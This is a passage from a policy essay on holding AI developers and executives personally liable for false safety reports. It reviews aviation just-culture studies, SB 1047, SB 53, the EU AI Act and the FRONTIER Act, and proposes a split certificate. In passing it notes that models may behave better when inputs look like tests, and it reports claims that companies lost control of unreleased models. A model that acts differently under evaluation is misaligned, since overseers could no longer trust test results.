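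Even within one company, people disagree about which conduct deserves punishment. Schuit (2021), in *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, found that the two groups disagreed about where acceptable behavior ends. EATM's *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022) warns that labels such as "negligence" and "wilful violation" look self-evident but are hard to apply. Even "false", which may seem clearer, is open to dispute, since a prosecutor might call it concealment to leave a doubtful test out of a report when the engineer who did so considers it a judgment.

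People can also experience the same law differently in different countries. Woodlock's *Procedural justice for all?* (2022) surveyed licensed aircraft engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, where the same European rules protect people who make honest mistakes but not gross negligence or willful violations. Swedish engineers were the most likely to consider the reporting process fair, while anxiety about legal consequences had the most influence in Portugal. Norman's *Whether Report?* found that in the United States, the principle of treating honest mistakes fairly had not spread much beyond pilots and flight dispatchers.

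Many people who withhold safety information fear their employer more than prosecution. *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* describes a survey of 270 pilots in Australia, 54% of whom withheld some safety information because they lacked confidence that their airline would treat them fairly, mainly because they feared reprisal from it. Houtman likewise found that people seldom gave fear of judicial punishment as their first reason for not reporting. Some felt ashamed, and others found the process too much trouble. Limiting a false-statement law to deliberate lies will not reassure an engineer who expects her manager to punish her for bad news.

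None of these studies asked people about false-statement laws. Researchers could describe to engineers an honest error, a careless omission and a deliberate lie in a report to a regulator, and ask how likely each is to lead to prosecution. If the engineers gave similar answers for all three, even a narrow law might make honest people defensive, and explaining the law better could help. If they distinguished clearly between the three, a law against lying would cause less defensiveness among honest people than the Dutch prosecution did.

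### Recognizing defensive documentation

Outsiders often cannot tell self-protection from good practice, as with the files that British bank managers keep. A useful record gives someone information they need in time to act on it, while a defensive one serves mainly to prove that its author told someone, or to leave an opponent nothing to quote. Researchers can look for signs of defensive records, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

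| Sign | What would measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | Recipients per safety message, and how many of them open it or act on it | More people need the information |
| Vaguer conclusions | Share of reports that give a failure rate, a likely cause and a recommendation | The evidence is unclear |
| Oral discussion | Share of bad test results that lead to a call or meeting with no written note | Talking is faster in an emergency |
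| Legal review | Share of technical reports that lawyers edit, and the facts removed between drafts | Lawyers correct errors |
| Fewer recorded dissents | Objections in the minutes, compared with those in an anonymous survey | People agree |

The share of recipients who respond to a warning is more informative than the number who receive it. The Cruise engineer who posted his discovery to 77 colleagues had a large audience, but he was telling them something new and urgent. If he had instead sent them a weekly list of 200 possible hazards, with the dragging at number 143, he would have had proof that he had warned them, but few would have noticed the warning.

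Researchers could measure vagueness by giving outside engineers the test data, asking what conclusion it supports, and comparing their answers with the company's report. If the engineers agree that the brakes fail in about 15% of runs but the company reports only "some anomalies", uncertain evidence doesn't explain the vagueness.

Unrecorded conversations are hard to count because calendars and phone logs show when people spoke but not what they said. Suppose that before a new law, 10 of every 50 failed tests led to a call or meeting without notes, and that afterward 30 of every 50 did. Engineers may have become more afraid of writing things down, or a manager may have started a daily phone call. Interviews could help distinguish these explanations, as could checking whether engineers had also started reporting routine test results by phone instead of in writing.

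Lawyers can make a report better or worse. Comparing drafts would show whether they mostly corrected mistakes and added missing facts, or mostly removed failure rates and names. In the earlier braking report example, a lawyer's edit made a true sentence false, and counting the reports lawyers had reviewed would not have revealed that.

Researchers can learn little from a lack of recorded dissent unless they know how many people disagreed. Suppose 12 of 60 engineers say in an anonymous survey that they opposed a launch. If the minutes record ten objections, they capture most of the dissent. If the minutes record none, the engineers are either keeping quiet or objecting where nobody writes it down. An increase in recorded objections could also be defensive, if engineers started objecting to every launch to avoid blame.

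For all five measures, researchers would need to compare companies covered by a new personal-liability law with similar companies it doesn't cover, as in the studies of named audit partners. They would have to start collecting documents before the law took effect, because companies may not keep old drafts and chat messages, and people who already fear liability have little reason to hand them over.

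## Naming accountable individuals at AI developers

Researchers cannot yet make this comparison at AI developers because the main AI laws penalize companies, not individuals, for false safety reports. A 2024 California bill would have required a senior officer of each *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, to certify that the company was following the bill's safety rules. For part of that year, the bill would have made a false certificate a crime. Legislators removed the criminal penalty before passing the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A leading bill in Congress would have outside auditors sign instead of company officers.

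### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or models of similar ability. It was meant to stop them from helping anyone cause mass casualties or do at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) contained two main certificates. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, it had to submit a certificate under penalty of perjury explaining why, though the text did not specify who had to sign. If not, it could still train the model under safeguards, but it had to submit an annual certificate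 of compliance to the state, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. That certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, its test results, and the risk that the company's safety measures would not be enough.

The bill therefore attached the threat of perjury to a prediction about a model the company had not yet trained, but not to an officer's description of the dangers of a model that engineers had already tested, even though the prediction was harder to be sure of. For violations in general, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of what the model had cost to develop, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

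The April text also excused some honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly but in good faith judged a model safe would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the stricter rules. This gave companies a reason to correct themselves. But the 30 days started when training ended, not when someone found the error, so a company that discovered its mistake on day 31 got no protection.

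Later amendments combined the two ideas by requiring the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign the compliance certificate under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 legislators replaced the perjury penalty with civil ones. The bill that passed still required the officer to sign a statement of compliance describing what they had reviewed to verify it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, not because it required executives to sign.

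The perjury clause had drawn strong opposition. Critics, including the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury would require an intentional lie to the government, not a good-faith mistake.

Wiener was largely right about the law. A person commits perjury in California by willfully stating as true something she knows is false, and can spend up to four years in prison. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie. An honest belief is generally a defense, but a careful officer would still hesitate to sign "this model has no hazardous capability", since nobody can know that. She could safely sign a list of the tests her company had run and their results. The critics were therefore right to see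 a problem with certifying predictions, although they overstated the danger to honest people.

The critics' warning also mattered whether or not it was accurate, because people respond to a liability law as they understand it, as surveys of pilots and security chiefs suggest. A startup founder who had heard that she might go to jail over a stranger's misuse of her company's model would not have been much reassured to learn that perjury requires a knowingly false statement.

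### The laws now in force

California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor and legislators agreed to amend it, lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

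Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, even through carelessness. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers asks them to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company. These assignments resemble a British bank's responsibilities map, but they lack the personal penalties used to enforce it.

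None of the three laws requires an executive to certify a safety report, but general laws against lying still apply. An evaluation lead who knowingly gave a federal agency a false test result could face charges under section 1001 even if no AI law mentioned her role.

A dispute in December 2026 shows how such laws can come up in this industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had accused Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, of having "demonstrably lied to Congress". She had pressed him on whether he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to one customer, as he had told Bloomberg. Huang said he did not know that Nvidia chips were reaching China through this customer, and a member of the House accused him of willful blindness. These are politicians' accusations, not court findings. If prosecutors took up the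 matter, they would have to prove what Huang knew.

### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft covering many areas of AI policy, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by FPF, a think tank that works on privacy and technology law. A bill devoted to frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

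The July text would require a frontier developer to publish a report each time it released a new or substantially modified model, and the report would have to include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or "convey a false impression" about a subject the report must cover. This wording covers half-truths, which prosecutors find hard to prosecute under section 1001.

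The bill makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A person who sincerely believed a false figure did not knowingly misstate it, so she would not need the exception. The exception would matter more to a developer that knowingly simplified something for a good reason, for example by describing a dangerous test vaguely so that readers could not repeat it.

The developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and name three points of contact, but the main contact's only stated duty is to receive inquiries, and no executive would have to sign anything. False information in the registration would cost the developer $10,000 a day.

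The bill would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The lead auditor, not an employee of the developer, would sign the results. The audit report would have to list everyone who worked on the audit and assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. An auditor could therefore criticize a developer that gave its safety head a title but no power to delay a release. But the bill does not require the developer to give the regulator the safety head's name, and she would not answer for failures as a British senior manager does.

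Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The assessor's lead partner would certify that each report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". A Sarbanes-Oxley certification is limited to what the signer knows, but this one would not be. The partner would be vouching for facts stored mostly on computers she does not control. She could protect herself by describing any limits on her access, which the bill requires her to report.

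The bill forbids assessors to knowingly misrepresent or omit material facts but sets no fine for doing so. The assessor's firm could lose its license, though it would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A partner who lied to the Commerce Department could still face charges under section 1001, so an outside assessor who signs has some personal exposure, mostly under existing law.

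Developers themselves would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A false statement in a public report on a model would be a violation only if the developer made it knowingly. Very large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a report after each assessment, and a material misrepresentation or omission in that report would be a violation even without proof of knowledge. The ban on knowing falsehoods does not mention developers' confidential incident reports and quarterly risk summaries to the Commerce Department, so the government would probably have to rely on section 1001 if someone lied in those.

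### The bill's criminal clause

The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under one clause, a person who willfully violated such an order, or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to stop using a model internally, and the chief executive tells an engineer to keep it running for another week. The executive could be guilty of directing the violation, and the engineer of committing it if he knew about the order. If the executive also told the department that the model was off, that lie could be prosecuted separately under section 1001.

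The clause would not apply if the company avoided an order by lying, because an executive who hid the test result that would have led the Secretary to act would have no order to disobey. Under the July text, people who defy the regulator would thus face more severe penalties than people who mislead it, although a regulator that depends on developers for information may never learn that it should issue an order.

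### The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI and MONITOR

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compared the revised bill with two rival bills in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not joined it.

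The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the draft's enforcement tools as civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

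Neither the comparison nor the press release mentions a certificate signed by an executive or a personal penalty for a false safety report. Both are summaries that could omit such a provision, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. MONITOR's approval process would be the easiest place to add a signature requirement, because companies must make specific claims to get approval. The nuclear regulator extended its deliberate misconduct rule to applicants in 1998 for a similar reason.

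States might also require a certificate. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred them from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, which would probably have ruled out a state certificate on those subjects. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws.

| Law or bill | Who signs | Who pays for a false statement under it |
|---|---|---|
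| SB 1047, April 2024 | A senior officer, for models the developer could not judge safe | The company, and anyone who committed perjury in a safety determination |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | A senior officer | The company |
| California's SB 53 | No executive | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | No executive | The company |
| EU AI Act | No executive | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside auditors and assessors | The developer; an assessor's firm can lose its license |

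### Lying and causing harm

Lying about a danger and causing harm are separate wrongs, but many proposals for personal liability treat them as one. A developer might truthfully tell a regulator that its safeguards failed 30 of 100 tests, release the model anyway, and cause harm when hackers use it to shut down a hospital. Another might lie by reporting no failures when there were 30, yet cause no harm because nobody happens to misuse its model.

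The SAFE AI Act's liability clause deals with harm, as does a Senate draft that would give AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a false-statement law, a court decides whether someone told the truth, which is a narrower and often easier question than whether a developer was careful enough.

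Liability for harm can also make people less candid. If a developer admits that its safeguards failed 30 tests, the victims' lawyers will quote the admission. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to run fewer tests or describe them vaguely, so a legislature that adds liability for harm needs stronger disclosure rules. Requiring every developer to run and report the same tests would help, because developers could no longer avoid bad results by skipping tests.

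### The case for personal liability

In a Fortune commentary titled *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argued that AI executives should face personal legal consequences. Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in Anthropic and xAI, so the rule he proposes could cost companies he partly owns. He wrote that being legally responsible for his products kept him awake at night, and that this was a good thing. By his account, personal liability made him worry about what was missing from the safety checklist and make sure that problems reached him early.

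He argued that companies often treat penalties as an ordinary expense, while AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger others. The penalties in the FRONTIER Act support his point. A company that had just passed the bill's revenue threshold for a very large developer would take in about $4.6 million a day. If each day that a false report stayed online counted as a new violation, 30 days would cost the company at most $30 million, or about a week's revenue.

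A fine on the company would cost the people in charge little. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a developer worth $100 billion, and hiding a failed test lets it release a model early, which raises its value by 1%. The executive's stake gains $10 million. If the company later pays a $30 million fine, the stake loses about $300,000. Economic theory supports personal penalties when company discipline is weak, and discipline is likely to be weakest when the person responsible for it benefits from the lie.

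Tsetis would hold executives responsible when they knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, when they underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or when they hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish them for every failure, and he left open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Hiding a problem from a regulator and "inadequately" funding a safety team are very different kinds of conduct. Hiding a problem can be lying, and a court can judge it by comparing what an executive knew with what she told the regulator. To judge whether she funded a safety team inadequately, a court would have to decide how much safety research is enough, and experts disagree about that. If one law covered both, an honest executive might fear prosecution over her budget and write less about it.

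US food and drug law can hold executives liable who have not lied. They can be guilty of a misdemeanor if they had the power to prevent a violation and did not, even if they knew nothing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had assigned the problem to others. A similar rule for AI would leave executives guessing what counts as a violation, because no test for an unsafe model is as clear as the presence of rats.

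Section 1001 applies to an AI executive who lies to a federal agency, so Tsetis also overstated the gap when he wrote that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable. The US does lack a rule requiring a particular executive to vouch for safety information, which would make it harder for her to say later that she never saw it.

### The case against it

Companies can answer that existing law already punishes liars and that new penalties would mostly frighten honest people. For example, an evaluation lead who would otherwise warn that her tests probably missed something might report only the score, for fear that a prosecutor would later quote the warning. AI developers have published long reports on their models' dangers partly by choice, and a company could cut these reports to the legal minimum if its staff faced personal penalties for errors.

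Personal liability might also fall on the wrong person. A safety head who loses an argument about a release date may still have to write the report that defends the release. If she is the only person who signs it, the chief executive can use her as a scapegoat, and capable people may refuse the job. Security chiefs already consider liability protections important when choosing a new job.

Some advocates of strict AI regulation have put other measures before personal liability. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The coalition asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It also said whistleblower protection was worth considering, but did not ask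 for personal liability. An auditor with access to the test logs can discover a false figure even if executives are not personally liable for it.

Audits and signatures can support each other. The auditor can check only the records she receives, and the signer has a reason to make sure she receives them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the auditor to certify a report that depends on the developer's records, but it doesn't require anyone at the developer to certify that those records are complete. Of the signatures the text omits, this one would be the most useful.

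### Testing the arguments at an AI developer

AI evaluations are much less certain than braking tests. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help with a biological weapon and it never helps. Under a standard statistical rule, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At that rate, the model would help 10,000 times in a million later requests. A model may also behave better when its inputs look like a test, or solve harder problems when someone gives it better tools. An engineer can therefore report a result truthfully and still be badly wrong about what the model can do.

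Uncertainty about what test results mean is a strong argument against punishing people whose predictions fail, but a weak one against punishing people who misreport results. Developers can accurately report the number of attempts and failures even when its meaning is uncertain. Uncertainty does make lies easier to hide, because a dishonest evaluation lead can discard a bad run and claim she thought the test was faulty. Regulators can limit this by requiring developers to list every run, including rejected ones, and to record the reason for each rejection at the time.

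Frequent releases create more chances for mistakes. Suppose a developer releases six models or major updates a year, files a report for each, and 3% of its honest reports contain an important error. Over three years, or 18 reports, the chance of at least one such error is about 42%. If every error exposed the signer to liability, few people would sign for long. A knowledge standard makes the risk tolerable because an honest signer is not guilty, though she may still have to explain the error to an investigator.

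When a developer releases a model quickly, the tested version may also differ from the released one. If a full set of tests takes ten days and engineers keep training the model until three days before release, some results must come from an earlier version. Using those results is often reasonable, but a report that doesn't disclose the difference will mislead readers. The signers should therefore state which version each result came from.

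Knowledge at an AI developer is as scattered as it was at Cruise or GM. One team trains the model, another tests it, a third builds the filters that block harmful requests, and executives decide when to release it. A certificate signed only by the chief executive would rest on sub-certifications from all of them, while one signed only by the evaluation lead would not show whether anyone overruled her. Dividing the certificate among the people who know each part would work better, provided that someone is responsible for how the parts connect.

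Signers may also leave the company. If each of three signers has an 80% chance of staying each year, the chance that all three are still there after two years is about 26%. An investigator who starts then will probably have to ask a former employee what she meant, and her old employer may control the records she needs to defend herself. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to keep its compliance audit reports for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward. The same rule should apply to test logs and earlier drafts, and former signers should be able to see the records behind their own statements.

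Turnover is also a reason for the evaluation lead to sign early. If she signs when she finishes the tests, before executives choose a release date, a later signer cannot quietly change her results.

### A model certificate

The certificate below is an example for a fictional developer's release planned for November 10. Each person signs only their own part.

> **Evaluation lead:** My team planned 12 tests for dangerous capabilities and completed 11. Annex A lists every run, including those we stopped, repeated or rejected, with our reasons. Nine tests used version 7, which the company plans to release, and two used version 6. In the cyberattack test, version 7 solved 14 of 40 tasks. The highest estimate I received from anyone on my team was 22 with better tools. I compared the figures in this report with the test logs on November 3. **Safety head:** I have read Annex A. The safeguards in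 Annex B were working in version 7 when my team checked them on November 4. Outside testers found three ways around them. We have fixed two, and the third still works. I believe this release complies with our published safety framework, for the reasons in Annex C. I know of four written objections to the release. All four are in Annex D, in their authors' own words. **Chief executive:** I have read this certificate and all its annexes. I met the evaluation lead and the safety head on November 5 and asked each of them what worried them most. The safety head asked for two more weeks of testing, and I allowed one. I decided to release version 7. I have not asked anyone to change or withhold a result, and I know of no result, incident or objection that contradicts this certificate or is missing from it.

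The certificate contains few predictions, and it labels the safety head's opinion as a belief. Most of the other sentences describe what someone did, saw or decided, so an investigator can check them against logs, messages and calendars.

| Signer | What they should not have to sign | Evidence that could prove their part false |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | "The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" | A run missing from Annex A, or an email with a higher estimate |
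| Safety head | "Nobody can get around our safeguards" | An objection they received and left out, or a message saying they thought the release broke the framework |
| Chief executive | "The test results are correct" | A message asking someone to drop a result, or a warning they received and did not disclose |

The last sentence of the chief executive's certificate, which says that she knows of nothing missing, is the hardest to sign. But she can sign it truthfully if nobody tells her anything, so it does less than it might to discourage her from avoiding bad news. The meeting is meant to prevent this. If the evaluation lead tells her on November 5 about a missing test, she can no longer sign truthfully without disclosing it. If the lead says nothing and the lead's own certificate also omits the test, the lead is accountable for the omission.

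The sentence about the two extra weeks is also deliberate. A regulator cannot tell from a test score whether the company rushed, but it can ask why an executive gave her safety head half the time he wanted. There may be a good answer, and an executive who must disclose such a decision has a reason to prepare one.

### Attaching dissent

An employee who disagrees with a filing should be able to attach a short statement to it identifying the claim she disputes, her evidence, and what would change her mind. The signers may reply to the statement but not edit it. She should receive a copy of the filing so she knows whether her objection reached the regulator. If she fears for her job, the company can remove her name from the public version, and the regulator can keep it confidential.

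An employee's written objection should not count as an admission by the company, or lawyers will press employees not to write one. It should also not protect its author from liability for her own lies, so an engineer who falsified a test result would remain liable even if she objected to the release.

Employees might object to everything to protect themselves. Asking them for a specific claim and evidence should discourage this, and a regulator can compare the written objections with an anonymous survey. If many engineers say in the survey that they opposed the release but none objected in writing, a certificate that lists no dissent is misleading, even if everyone who signed it told the truth.

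Protection from retaliation matters more here than the form. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have barred developers from punishing employees who told the attorney general about suspected violations, and SB 53 gives some safety staff similar protection. Without such protection, the people with the most useful objections may decide it is safer to share them privately than to record them in an annex.

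### Correcting errors

Suppose that in January an engineer finds a bug in the program that graded the cyberattack test. The model had solved 19 of the 40 tasks, not 14. The evaluation lead did not lie in November, but she now knows that the regulator has a false figure.

She should have to correct the error soon after learning of it, for example within 72 hours, the FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents. She would quote the old sentence, give the new one, and explain who found the error and when. The safety head and the chief executive would then state whether the new figure changes their parts. If the safety framework called for stronger safeguards above 15 tasks, the company would have to add them or explain why it had not.

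The deadline for correcting a false statement should start when someone discovers the error, unlike the deadline in SB 1047. If the signer has left the developer, her successor should file the correction and send her a copy, and she should be free to file her own correction.

A law could promise that regulators will not penalize a signer for an honest error that she corrects on time. The promise should cover every agency that could act on the correction, but not signers who knew the statement was false when they signed it. Employees of US carmakers ignored a narrower promise in the vehicle-safety law for more than 20 years. A correction rule for AI would therefore also need a credible penalty for staying silent and a regulator that treated the first few corrections fairly.

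The FRONTIER Act offers a partial model for errors that the company does not correct. If an outside assessor concludes that a developer's report to the Commerce Department about an assessment is misleading or no longer accurate, the assessor must tell the department within seven days. The same duty could extend to a signed certificate. The evaluation lead would then know in January that someone else might report the grading bug if she did not.

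For a minor update, the evaluation lead could list only what had changed since version 7 and which tests her team had repeated. The full certificate would be required for new models and substantial modifications, for which the FRONTIER Act would already require a public report. Developers would still have an incentive to call a major change minor, so an auditor should check how they classify a sample of their changes.
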